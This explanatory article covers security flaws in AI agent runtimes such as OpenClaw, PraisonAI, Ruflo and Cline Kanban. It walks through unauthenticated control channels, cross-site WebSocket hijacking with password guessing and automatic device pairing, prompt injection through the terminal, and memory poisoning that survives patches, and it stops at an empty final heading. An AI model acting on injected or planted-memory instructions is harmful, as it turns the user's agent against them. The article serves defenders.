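# Remote code execution and privilege escalation in AI agent runtimes

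## Agent runtimes and the channels that control them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that can change files, send messages or start programs. The model only produces text. A separate program, the agent runtime, sends the model its instructions, carries out any tool calls in its replies, and keeps the agent's sessions and credentials between tasks. Many runtimes have a control channel, a network interface through which people give the runtime orders and change its settings.

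Whoever controls that channel can often run programs on the machine behind it. When an outsider does this over a network, it is called remote code execution (RCE). Privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond those granted to one's account or process. On a Unix system, the highest level is root, the account that can do anything on the machine. Both problems have been found many times in agent runtimes. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories (public notices that describe a flaw) against a single runtime between January 31 and April 15, 2026.

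That runtime, OpenClaw, is open-source software that people install on a laptop or rented server and talk to from chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project. It was called Clawd and Clawdbot until Anthropic's lawyers objected to the resemblance to Claude, Anthropic's model. It was then called Moltbot for a few days, and became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. In the post announcing that name, Steinberger reported that the project had more than 100,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks programmers use to follow a project) after two months. Suwansathit and colleagues report more than 200,000 within weeks of that post. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, a foundation took over the project, and version 2.0 came out at the end of August.

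*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists thirty related projects, some small enough to run on a microcontroller. The projects differ in how much authority they give the agent and how tightly the runtime confines it, so a flaw in one does not necessarily affect the others.

### The gateway and what it holds

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a long-lived server process. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one gateway per machine, which alone owns the connections to the messaging services. Clients and nodes connect to the gateway. Clients are the programs people use to give orders: a command-line tool, a Mac app, and a web page called Control UI. Nodes are devices the agent can use, such as a phone with a camera or a computer on which it can run commands.

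Clients and nodes connect to the same server, which by default listens on port 18789 of 127.0.0.1, the loopback address that a computer uses to reach itself. Other machines cannot connect to that address, but any program on the same machine can, including the web browser. *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (Oasis Security, 2026) traces the default to an assumption that local access deserves trust, and hostile web pages exploit that assumption.

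The gateway stores the configuration and chat sessions, and it keeps the connections to model providers and messaging accounts, along with the API keys and logins they require. Suwansathit and colleagues also found in its code a registry of connected nodes, a list of commands awaiting approval and a queue of pending messages. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, call the gateway a key trust boundary because pairing, authentication and routing all happen there. This arrangement is convenient, but a person who takes over the gateway gets every device and account connected to it.

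An operator, meaning a person or program authorized to give the gateway orders, can run commands by design. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats every authenticated caller as a trusted operator, along with anyone who can edit the files in the gateway's settings directory. It describes commands on paired nodes as remote execution at the operator's level. The project supports one gateway per person, or per team whose members trust each other. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts. A bug report that amounts to "an operator can run commands" therefore describes intended behavior. A vulnerability has to let somebody become an operator without permission, or let a limited operator exceed their limits.

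### One order, from the client to the command

Suppose a user opens the Control UI and asks the agent to convert a folder of photographs to a smaller format.

The browser first opens a WebSocket, a connection that starts as an HTTP request and then stays open so that either side can send data at any time. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) defines the opening exchange. The client sends an HTTP request that asks for an upgrade and includes a random key. The server appends a string that is the same for every WebSocket server, computes a SHA-1 hash of the result and returns the hash with status code 101. If the hash is not the one the client expects, the client drops the connection. A matching hash shows that the server processed the WebSocket request, but the exchange does not establish who the client is.

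Two other headers in the opening request are relevant to that question. MDN's *Host header* defines Host as the host name and port of the server the request is going to. Origin gives the scheme, host name and port of the web page whose script opened the connection. When the gateway serves the Control UI from its default address, both headers contain 127.0.0.1 and port 18789. A script on another website would produce the same Host but a different Origin, and the standard leaves it to the server to reject the connection. Scripts cannot alter either header because the browser sets them. Programs other than browsers can omit Origin or invent one, so checking it protects against web pages and little else.

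With the connection open, OpenClaw runs a second handshake of its own, which OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake* documents.

1. The gateway sends a challenge with a nonce, a value that it uses only once.
2. The client replies with a connect request. It names the role and the permissions it wants, presents a token (a secret string) or a password, and signs the nonce with a private key that identifies the device.
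3. If the device is new, it needs pairing: an existing operator has to approve it. For direct connections from the loopback address the gateway can grant this approval automatically, to spare people at their own keyboard the extra step.
4. The gateway answers with the role and permissions it has granted, and may add a device token for the next connection.

The gateway closes the connection if the first message is not a connect request. OpenClaw also has modes in which a trusted proxy authenticates the user. Another mode disables the shared secret and, according to the documentation, is only for private networks.

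The client can now send its request to the agent. The gateway looks up which permission the request needs, checks that the client has it, and immediately replies with an identifier for the run. It then sends progress reports over the same connection. The request also includes a key that lets the gateway detect repeats, so a client can retry after a dropped connection without making the agent do the job twice.

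Next, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, the runtime combines standing instruction files, the text of any installed skills (packages of instructions that extend the agent) and the earlier conversation, and sends them to the model provider. The reply contains a tool call, a structured request to run an image converter on the folder. The runtime carries out simple tools, such as reading a file, inside its own process. Shell commands go through the gateway to the machine that will execute them, in this case the user's laptop.

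That machine applies its approval rules before it runs anything. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the two main settings. One allows no commands, only those on an allowlist, or all commands. The other sets whether the user is asked for approval never, only for commands missing from the list, or every time. The gateway sends each prompt to the connected operator clients and waits for an answer. It records the exact command, working directory and session, and rejects the run if any of these has changed by the time the approval arrives. Otherwise a caller could show the user one command and run another. For a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the script file, and denies the run if someone edits the file in between.

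By default, OpenClaw allows every command without prompting the user. Its developers describe this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator, but it becomes a weakness when someone else is the operator.

Finally, the command runs either in a sandbox (here, a Docker container) or directly in the host's shell. The output returns to the session, where the model reads it and then proposes another tool call or answers the user.

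When someone sends an instruction from WhatsApp, an adapter for that service checks the sender against an allowlist and puts the message in the gateway's queue. The sender has no token and never connects to the control channel. From the model call onward, the message follows the same path as one sent over the control channel, and everyone allowed to message the agent shares its authority to use tools.

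### Scopes, user accounts and root

OpenClaw's gateway attaches named permissions, called scopes, to an operator's connection or device token. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* listed ten scopes in October 2026. The following five matter most for security.

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| operator.read | Reading status, logs and sessions |
| operator.write | Sending messages to the agent, invoking tools, relaying ordinary commands to nodes; includes operator.read |
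| operator.approvals | Handling approval requests for commands and plugins |
| operator.pairing | Managing paired devices and nodes, with further checks on what the holder may approve |
| operator.admin | Everything in the other scopes, plus changes to settings, updates and the approval rules |

Scopes can limit access to less than full control. For example, when a user pairs a phone with a setup code, the phone gets a token that lets it read, write and answer approval prompts, but not administer the gateway or pair other devices. If a paired device later requests more access, it needs new approval.

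OpenClaw treats anyone who presents the gateway's shared token or password as a trusted operator. On the gateway's HTTP interfaces, either credential grants the full default set of scopes even if the caller asks for fewer. An attacker who steals the shared token therefore gains much more access than one who steals a phone's device token.

Nodes connect under their own role and hold no operator scopes. Each node declares which commands it offers, and the gateway checks them against its own allowlist. If a node declares that it can run system commands, only an operator with both the operator.pairing and operator.admin scopes can approve it.

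In practice, operator.write is closer to operator.admin than the table suggests. An operator with write access can message the agent, which can run commands without anyone's approval under the default settings. Administrator access still matters on a machine whose owner has tightened the rules, because an administrator can change them. OpenClaw describes scopes as a guardrail inside one trusted group and recommends separate gateways where people need real separation.

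The gateway runs as one process under one operating system account, and the commands it starts have that account's rights. Holding operator.admin does not change those rights. If a user starts the gateway from an ordinary login, its administrator can read that user's documents, source code, SSH keys and browser profile, which for most victims is already the worst of the damage. The administrator cannot replace system files or read other users' private files. If the user starts the gateway as root on a rented server, operator.admin amounts to root from the first command. Each paired node also has its own account, so one administrator may be an ordinary user on the laptop and root on the server. Root inside a container controls the container and reaches the host only if the confinement fails.

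A flaw that turns operator.read access into operator.admin is different from one that turns an ordinary account into root, but news reports tend to treat them as the same.

### Misleading the model and bypassing it

An outsider can make an agent runtime do harm in two broad ways. One is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Li and colleagues give hidden text in a web page, document or email as typical carriers. In a chatbot the damage might end at a wrong answer, but an agent may send off a private file. The attacker needs no token and breaks no access rule. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the runtime has no basis for distinguishing the resulting tool call from one the operator wanted.

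Prompt injection has no complete remedy. Steinberger called it an industry-wide unsolved problem in January 2026, and OpenClaw advises users in its trust model to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what it could then do. The project closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attacker also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox.

Attackers can also bypass the model and send requests directly to the control channel. This works when the channel accepts strangers, trusts a connection it should have refused, or grants a client more than its scopes allow. Li and colleagues class these flaws as deployment vulnerabilities, alongside exposed services and weak authentication in any other server software. Training the model to resist manipulation does not prevent these attacks, because ordinary code handles a request to change a setting. If that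 code fails to check the caller properly, the change goes through without the model reading the request. The remedies are ordinary software fixes, which a maintainer can often ship within days.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 121 of the 470 advisories to the gateway's WebSocket interface, more than to any other part of OpenClaw. Of these, 7 are critical and 47 are high in severity. They attribute only 11 to the agent's context window, where prompt injection occurs. This comparison makes the model look safer than it is, because a project that does not regard prompt injection by itself as a vulnerability will publish few advisories about it, however often it happens. The gateway figure is more informative, although it too reflects where researchers chose to look.

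The two routes can meet, because some of the agent's tools send requests to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* explains that tools running inside the gateway pass these requests directly to its router without opening a WebSocket. According to an advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database, a model under an attacker's influence could therefore have changed gateway settings that only the operator should control. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity because their security model trusts the operator but not the AI model. In version 2026.4.23 they replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones, and the gateway tool now rejects any other change before sending the request.

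## Control channels that accept anyone on the network

Some agent runtimes have shipped control channels that carry out commands from any caller, without requiring a token, password or paired device. The risk depends on who can open a connection. Developers tend to leave out authentication because they expect only programs on the same computer to connect, which is often true when someone is trying out a tool on a laptop. That stops being true when the owner moves the software to a server or container, and the owner may not notice because the software works exactly as before.

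### How a private channel becomes a public one

When a server program starts, it gives the operating system an address to listen on. Only programs on the same machine can connect to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. The address 0.0.0.0 stands for all of the machine's network interfaces, so a server listening on it also accepts connections from the local network and, if the machine has a public address, from the internet. A home router normally blocks unrequested connections from outside, which leaves the server exposed only to other devices on the home network. A rented server may have no such protection, in which case anyone on the internet can connect unless a firewall blocks the port.

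Containers make it hard to avoid listening on all interfaces. Each container has its own loopback address, and nothing outside the container, not even the host computer, can connect to a server that listens there. Developers therefore let the server listen on all of the container's interfaces and publish the port, which makes Docker forward connections from the host into the container. Unless the configuration names an address, Docker publishes the port on every interface the host has, so a developer who only wanted to open a page on their own laptop exposes it to the whole network. Adding 127.0.0.1 to the line in the settings file that publishes the port keeps it private to the host.

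A reverse proxy can expose a gateway even when its listening address is correct. The proxy is a web server placed in front of another server, usually to add encryption or a domain name. It accepts the outside connection and opens a second one to the gateway. If both programs run on the same machine, the second connection comes from 127.0.0.1, no matter who started the first. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026), a Japanese report from February, reports that OpenClaw automatically approved local connections, which the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly considered reasonable for local development. Behind NGINX or Caddy, two common proxies, the gateway treated every connection as local.

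O'Reilly advised owners who use a proxy to set a gateway password or to fill in the gateway's list of trusted proxies. A password works regardless of where the caller is. The list works because a proxy normally records the original caller's address in a header, which the gateway should accept only from listed proxies because any client can write one. O'Reilly obtained an Anthropic API key, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and conversation histories from unprotected control pages.

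### PraisonAI's unused token setting

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running teams of agents. Its gateway had a configuration field for an authentication token, but the code that handled new WebSocket connections never enforced it. GCVE's *GHSA-CFH6-VR3J-QC3G* (2026) reproduces the project's April 1, 2026, advisory on this flaw, CVE-2026-34952. An owner who had set a token would have had little reason to suspect a problem, because their clients connected normally with or without it.

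The gateway accepted every connection, gave the client an identifier and processed whatever messages followed. A separate page on the same server showed anyone the names of the registered agents and the number of sessions and clients. A stranger could find out which agents existed and send any of them a message. According to the advisory, the consequences included running tools, reading files and calling outside services. The caller still had to go through an agent, so the damage depended on which tools the owner had given that agent.

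The person who reported the flaw showed that the check was missing by testing a server that listened on the loopback address. Whether strangers could reach a particular installation depended on the address its owner had set it to listen on and on any firewall in front of it.

OSV's *CVE-2026-34952* (2026) lists 4.5.97 as the first fixed version. The advisory's suggested code rejects clients with a mismatched token only if the owner has configured a token, so a gateway with no token set would remain open. A stricter design refuses all outside connections until a credential exists.

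Other parts of the project also lacked authentication. GitLab's advisory database describes a browser automation session that remote callers could use without credentials. Version 4.5.139 fixed the flaw. The database also lists a flaw in PraisonAI's JavaScript package, which handled requests with an invalid token the same way as requests with no token. That flaw was fixed in version 1.7.2.

Another case involved a small web server that PraisonAI could generate to let other programs give orders to the user's agents. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47393* explains that the generated server had authentication turned off, and that the sample configuration in the documentation made it listen on all interfaces. Someone who followed the quickstart therefore got a server that ran agents for any caller, with the owner's API keys available to the process. An earlier advisory had documented the problem, but the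 generator left authentication off by default until version 4.6.40. Users could turn it on, but they had to know that they needed to. Updating the generator does not change server files it has already produced, so anyone still running one should check its settings.

### RufRoot: 233 tools without a password

Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, is an open-source program that coordinates groups of agents working through Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The agents use tools through a bridge based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to call outside tools. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* quotes Noma Labs, Noma Security's research team, as saying that every tool call, agent action and memory operation went through this bridge. The bridge offered 233 tools, including ones for running shell commands, operating on databases, managing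 agents and storing memories.

The bridge required no authentication, and Ruflo's Docker settings file published the ports of both the bridge and MongoDB, the platform's database, on all interfaces. Noma Labs named the resulting flaw RufRoot (CVE-2026-59726). Noma Security's *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability in Widely Adopted Open Source AI Agent* (2026) reports that a single HTTP request could run commands inside a Ruflo deployment, and that the team confirmed this on a live installation with the default settings.

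The bridge exposed the shell tool directly, so an attacker, unlike a caller to PraisonAI's gateway, did not need an agent to carry out the request. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

SecurityWeek reports that commands run through RufRoot executed under an ordinary account inside the bridge's container, not as root. An attacker would have needed another weakness to reach the host. But the container's environment variables held the API keys for the model providers, which the attacker could read without further privilege and use to start their own agents at the victim's expense. The attacker could also read users' stored conversations and change the memory from which the agents worked.

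Noma Labs reported the flaw to Ruflo on June 30, 2026. The maintainer, Reuven Cohen, released a fix in version 3.16.3 within 24 hours, and Noma published its findings on July 29. The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026) quotes Cohen's release notes, in which he attributes the exposure to a bridge without authentication combined with defaults that bound both services to all interfaces.

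The fix changed both. The bridge now listens on the loopback address, and an owner who wants it public has to choose that explicitly and set up authentication. Mote, in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface*, lists the other changes:

- The terminal tool is off by default, so access to the bridge no longer includes a shell automatically.
- MongoDB requires authentication.
- The container's file system is read-only, which makes it harder to leave a backdoor among the program's files.
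- The bridge has an allowlist of websites whose scripts may read its responses.
- Automated tests check that the insecure defaults do not return in a later version.

The tests may be the most useful item on this list, because PraisonAI's generator kept its unsafe default long after an advisory described it. Changing the address protects against strangers on the network but not against other programs on the same machine, which is a reason to require a credential there too.

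### Why poisoned memory outlasts the patch

Ruflo's agents store what they have learned in AgentDB as entries the project calls patterns, which influence the agents' later output. An attacker with access to the bridge could add their own patterns. Cohen's release notes describe this as a way to steer future output, and Noma points out that it would affect other users of the platform long after the attacker had left.

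An update replaces the program but leaves the pattern store in place, and the new version still reads it. The patched software cannot distinguish a planted pattern from one that an agent learned during normal work. Each time the system retrieves the planted pattern, the model receives the attacker's text as background knowledge. The attacker delivers this prompt injection once, and the system then repeats it without any new connection that a firewall could block or a log could record.

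The project's own guidance, which Mote quotes, warns that a "patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning." Owners of an exposed installation also have to close the two ports, replace the API keys, and check the pattern store for planted entries and MongoDB for tampering. Noma also recommends rebuilding the containers from a clean image. A rebuild removes backdoors from the container but doesn't affect memory that the owner stores outside it and reconnects afterward.

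Data that survives a patch is an old problem, but an administrator account that an intruder adds to a website is a row in a table that somebody can compare against a list of staff. Mote argues that agent memory is harder to clean because it may be unstructured text, and because the system may have summarized a malicious instruction, copied it or merged it into other entries before anyone looks. Mote would prefer a clean rebuild wherever the integrity of the memory is in doubt, but concedes that this cannot be the normal way to recover. If a runtime recorded where each entry came from and kept earlier versions, its owner could restore the memory to its state before the break-in. Nobody has publicly documented an attack that poisoned a Ruflo installation this way, so such a cleanup remains untested in practice.

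### Counting exposed runtimes

Search engines such as Shodan and Censys continually connect to addresses across the internet and index the responses. Because OpenClaw's control page has a recognizable title and icon, anyone can search for machines that serve it. Several counts of these machines appeared in February 2026, soon after the project became popular, and another in October.

| Date in 2026 | What was counted | Result |
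|---|---|---|
| February | OpenClaw instances found by searching Shodan | 4,765 |
| February | Instances found by page title | 24,034 |
| February | Instances found by favicon, the small icon in a browser tab | 40,214 |
| February 12 | Internet-facing instances, later figure from the same research team | More than 135,000 |
| October | OpenClaw control panels in data from Censys | More than 54,000 |

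The Shodan figure comes from Mynavi News. The next three come from a report by the security company SecurityScorecard. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a guide on GitHub, dates that report to February 9. Some of the rise from 24,034 to 40,214 probably reflects a better search method, because the researchers switched from searching by title to searching by icon. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* presents the rise as growth during the investigation. The 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, since one address can host several.

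Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported the highest figure and noted a sharp jump from counts published earlier the same day. New installations can hardly account for such a large jump within hours. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* directs readers to a live dashboard that updates every 15 minutes. Such a running total depends heavily on how much of the internet the scanner has covered and when it drops machines that have gone offline.

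For the same reason, the October figure, which comes from a different company, does not show that exposure fell by more than half. Its source is ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios article, so the figure deserves some caution. The Axios article, which has the same title (Sabin, 2026), reported that the amount of AI infrastructure Censys found on the internet had grown by 63% in nine months. According to ClawBeat, it grew from about 164,000 systems to nearly 268,000, across 44 products. By comparison, exposure of industrial control systems rose by 4%, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026), which covers the same research.

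Sources disagree about why so many OpenClaw gateways were exposed to the internet. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard blamed the software's default address, which it gave as 0.0.0.0. OpenClaw's documentation gives the default as 127.0.0.1, and Oasis Security also describes a gateway that only local programs can reach. The documentation is the better authority on the intended default, but it does not establish what every release in early February did. The two accounts could both rest on accurate observations, because a scanner finds only exposed gateways and cannot tell from outside whether a changed setting, a published container port or a proxy exposed them. Owners can set the address explicitly instead of relying on the default.

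Some gateways in these counts may not be open to takeover. The control page loads before the user logs in, so its title and icon are visible even when the gateway rejects every connection that lacks a token. Testing whether a particular gateway admits strangers would mean trying to enter somebody else's computer, which researchers have legal and ethical reasons to avoid.

SecurityScorecard also classed 12,812 instances as vulnerable to remote code execution. Techzine lists three serious flaws with public exploit code and reports that most of the instances ran versions of OpenClaw older than 2026.1.29, which had fixed all three. None of these flaws lets an attacker simply connect and run a command. One requires the victim to open a malicious link, another affects the Mac app when it handles a malicious project path, and the third is an escape from the Docker sandbox, which requires some control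 over what runs inside it. If SecurityScorecard derived its figure from version numbers, all 12,812 instances urgently need updating, but an attacker acting alone could compromise only some of them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts the vulnerable share at 63%. The published counts do not support this, because 12,812 is 32% of the instances and 45% of the addresses.

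The scans also miss gateways that listen on a company's internal network, where any employee's infected laptop could reach them. Even a fully patched gateway that requires a token is exposed to future flaws in its login code, whereas a remote attacker cannot connect directly to one that listens only on the loopback address.

### Evidence of real attacks

Public sources document demonstrations of the two flaws described above but no confirmed attacks. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34952* includes an assessment of the PraisonAI flaw by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA listed the state of exploitation as proof of concept, meaning that working attack code existed, and judged that an attacker could automate the attack. It made that assessment on April 6, three days after the entry appeared, so the assessment doesn't cover the following months. Action1's *CVE-2026-59726* reports no verified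 exploitation of the Ruflo flaw.

Finding no signs of a break-in is weak reassurance, because an open channel has no failed logins to record, and SecurityWeek notes that someone who exploited RufRoot could have cleared the shell history afterward. An owner whose bridge was reachable before the update should follow the recovery steps anyway.

SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed OpenClaw instances to earlier breach activity, which Infosecurity Magazine takes as a sign that attacks were already under way. The correlation doesn't establish this, because the earlier breaches may have involved other software on the same server or a previous customer with the same IP address. OpenClaw was also less than three months old when the report came out.

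The best evidence of actual attacks concerns nginx-ui, a web interface for administering the NGINX web server. It offers its functions to AI agents through MCP, as Ruflo's bridge does, though it is not an agent runtime. Claw Times, citing the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future and the news site BleepingComputer, reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw called MCPwn (CVE-2026-33032). Without logging in, anyone on the network could call all 12 of the program's MCP tools, including one that rewrites the web server's configuration, and could take over the server with two requests. The developers had failed to apply the existing authentication check to this part of the program. They fixed the flaw in version 2.3.4, released on March 15, 2026, by adding 27 characters of code.

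## How a web page connects to an agent on the visitor's computer

Other machines cannot connect to a gateway that listens only on the loopback address, but the user's own browser can, and it runs code from every site the user visits. A script on any of those sites can request a connection to 127.0.0.1. An attacker who gets a victim to open a page can therefore reach a control channel that no internet scan would find.

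Oasis Security, which sells software for controlling what AI agents may access, published two attacks of this kind in 2026. The first, published in February, was against OpenClaw, and the second, published in May, was against Cline Kanban, a tool for managing coding agents. Both papers end by promoting the company's product, but the findings are credible because the developers of both tools accepted them and released fixes.

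### Why the browser lets the connection through

The browser's same-origin policy stops a script loaded from one origin from reading responses from another. Without it, any page could request the visitor's webmail and read the reply. A server can let other origins read its responses by naming them in Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) headers. For some cross-origin requests, such as those carrying JSON data, the browser first sends a preliminary request to check whether the server allows the actual one, and sends the actual one only if it does.

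A server gets much of this protection even if its developer never thought about other websites, because the browser treats a missing header as a refusal. But the browser still sends the simplest requests and only withholds the reply, so the server may already have acted on them.

WebSockets get none of this protection. CORS depends on inspecting the headers of an HTTP response before a script may read it, and, as Layani (2026), in *Hijacking the Agent*, explains, a WebSocket leaves HTTP behind after the opening exchange. A server that ignores the question of other websites is therefore open to all of them. The resulting attack, cross-site WebSocket hijacking, goes like this:

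1. The victim opens a page that contains the attacker's script. The attacker may own the site or have broken into somebody else's.
2. The script asks the browser to open a WebSocket to 127.0.0.1 and the port on which the agent's server listens. Because the browser makes the connection, that address means the victim's computer and not the web server that sent the page.
3. The browser sends the opening request with an Origin header that names the page's true site. It does not first ask the server whether it accepts such connections.
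4. The server can compare the header with the addresses of its own pages and refuse. If it never looks at the header, it accepts.
5. The script can now read everything the server sends, and send whatever it likes, until the page closes.

As Layani notes, the WebSocket standard says only that servers "should" validate the header, which is a recommendation and not a requirement.

Listening only on the loopback address blocks connections from other machines, but this connection starts in the victim's own browser. A firewall at the edge of the network can observe only the page load. The connection reaches the server from 127.0.0.1, as one from the user's own command-line tool would, and only the Origin header shows that a web page's script opened it.

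The technique is older than AI agents. In its classic form, it targets a website where the visitor is logged in, and the server accepts the connection because the browser attaches the visitor's cookies. A server on the loopback address often trusts connections from the same computer, so the attacker doesn't need cookies. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an example from January 2025 in Vite, a tool for building websites. Any site could send requests to a developer's local Vite server and read the responses, partly because the server did not check the origin of WebSocket connections. Vite's developers fixed this in versions 6.0.9, 5.4.12 and 4.5.6. The weakness is cataloged as CWE-1385.

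In an interview for TechNadu's *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*, Layani said that the attack on Cline was "built from old parts" and that the power of the program at the other end of the connection was new. A hijacked agent runtime can run commands, whereas a hijacked development server leaks source code.

### ClawJacked: guessing the gateway's password from a web page

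OpenClaw's gateway checked the Origin header only for some clients. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes how this gap and two others let a website take over a password-protected gateway. The press named the flaw ClawJacked.

Every client sends the gateway its type, such as web dashboard, embedded chat window, command-line tool or phone app. The gateway checked the origin only for the dashboard and the chat window, because the other clients do not run in a browser and normally have no origin to check. But it relied on the client's own description of its type, so a script on a malicious web page could identify itself as the command-line tool and skip the check, even though the browser still attached the site's address to the request.

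The script then needed the password. For connections from other computers, the gateway allowed ten attempts in 60 seconds, then locked the caller out for five minutes. It exempted loopback connections from this limit and did not log their failed attempts. In Oasis's lab, a script in an ordinary browser tab made more than 300 guesses a second, although each guess needed a new connection, a signed reply to the gateway's challenge and a login attempt.

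The table compares the times Luz gives with those for an attacker who stayed just within the ordinary limit of ten guesses a minute.

| Passwords to try | Without a limit | At ten guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under a second | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | About 30 seconds | About 17 hours |
| 100,000 | About five minutes | About a week |

The limit would have made the longer lists impractical because the page has to stay open throughout, but it would not have protected an owner whose password was among the hundred most common.

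The last obstacle was device pairing, but the gateway automatically approved devices it classified as local. It based this on the connection's network address, which is 127.0.0.1 for a script in the victim's browser. The script could therefore create its own device identity, and the gateway accepted it without showing the user anything.

Each of these choices is defensible on its own. If the gateway had checked the origin of every browser connection, it would have blocked the script before its first guess. The other two exemptions would then have helped only programs already running on the computer, and those can often read the gateway's files directly. If the missing origin check had been the only fault, the script could have connected, but it would have faced a limit on guesses and then needed the user's approval on screen. Automatic pairing does little harm as long as the secret is hard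 to guess and strangers cannot connect. OpenClaw combined all three exemptions, each based on the assumption that whatever connects from the loopback address belongs to the user.

Oasis demonstrated the whole chain from an unrelated website, including a conversation with the victim's agent, with nothing visible on the victim's screen. The script gained administrator-level scopes and could read the user's chat histories and send messages through connected services such as Telegram or Slack. The gateway redacted API keys when it returned its settings, but the attacker could ask the agent to search the user's Slack messages for other keys. A paired node's approval rules still applied to commands run on it, but an administrator could change those rules.

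An administrator could also schedule jobs and approve more devices, and these would remain after the browser tab was closed. An owner who ran an older version with a weak password should check the scheduled jobs and approved devices after updating, because the update does not by itself remove what an intruder has added.

### Why a random token would have held

The attack needed a password that a person had chosen. OpenClaw also lets an owner protect the gateway with a token, which Luz describes as a long random string, so a script has no list of likely tokens to try. If a token contains 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying half of them would take more than 10²⁸ years at 300 guesses a second, and more than 10²² years at a million times that rate.

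A gateway with a strong random secret would have withstood the guessing, so reports that any website could take over any OpenClaw installation were overstated. A gateway with authentication turned off would have been more exposed than one with a weak password, because the script could have connected without guessing a password.

OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw high in severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after the report. Oasis doesn't explain in either of its accounts what the fix changed, but the mistaken assumptions suggest remedies. A gateway can check the origin whenever a request includes one, regardless of how the client identifies itself. It can also count failed passwords from the loopback address as it does those from other addresses, and ask the user before pairing a device that connects through a browser. OpenClaw's documentation still describes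 automatic approval for direct loopback connections, so the maintainers evidently kept it for at least some clients.

Some papers treat ClawJacked as the same flaw as CVE-2026-25253, in which a malicious link exposed the gateway's token. Different researchers found the two flaws, and the maintainers fixed them about four weeks apart. A gateway running version 2026.1.29 was safe from the link but still open to password guessing. The difference also matters when choosing a secret, because a random token is hard to guess but gives no protection once stolen.

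### Cline Kanban: three connections without a lock

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers run from the command line. Its Kanban feature adds a web page with a task board where developers can assign work to agents and watch their progress. The page gets its data from a server on port 3484 of the loopback address. Layani found that this server accepted any WebSocket connection without checking its origin or requiring a password or token.

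The server had three WebSocket endpoints. As soon as a client connected to the first, it sent the developer's project folders, task descriptions, git branches and the agent's chat messages, then kept sending updates until the connection closed. The second was attached to the agent's terminal, the text window where the developer gives it instructions, and passed on whatever it received as if the developer had typed it. The third could stop a running task.

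The state endpoint also gave an attacker the information needed to connect to a terminal. A client had to name a task and a workspace, and the endpoint sent out both whenever an agent started work. A malicious page could therefore connect to the endpoint, wait for the developer to start a task, and then give the agent an instruction. The data leaked whenever Kanban was running, but command execution needed an active task. OSV's *Cline Kanban Server has a Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026) describes a demonstration page that carried out the attack and made the developer's Mac display a system dialog as proof. The finder tested the attack in Chrome, Firefox and Arc.

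Unlike most attacks on a control channel, this one went through the model. The injected text arrived as the developer's own instruction, so the model had no reason to distrust it. By default, Cline also ran with a "bypass permissions" setting, which let the agent run shell commands and change files without asking each time. Oasis recommended turning this setting off, which restores a chance to notice an unexpected command. But if the approval prompt appears in the terminal the attacker can type into, the attacker may be able to answer it.

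Such an attack is hard to spot afterward. According to Layani, the server did not log the origin of its connections, and the injected text looked the same as the developer's. To security software that watches for suspicious programs, the attack would look like an agent starting a shell command, which coding agents do routinely.

Layani gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.7, and the public advisory (CVE-2026-44211) gives it 9.6. Both scores are in the critical range.

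Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd as saying that version 0.1.66 of the Kanban package fixes the flaw. The advisory instead covers the main Cline package, listing versions up to 2.13.0 as affected and no fixed version, so a scanner that relies on it may not recognize the fix. Developers should check the version of Kanban itself.

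VPNCentral's *Critical Cline AI agent flaw lets websites hijack local developer sessions* reports that, according to Kanban's changelog, version 0.1.66 added checks of the origin and the host name. In addition to these checks, the advisory had recommended that the server generate a random secret each time it starts, give it to its own page and require it on every connection. Programs other than browsers can fake an origin, so the secret would help keep one user's programs out of another user's agent on a shared machine.

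### What Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari do now

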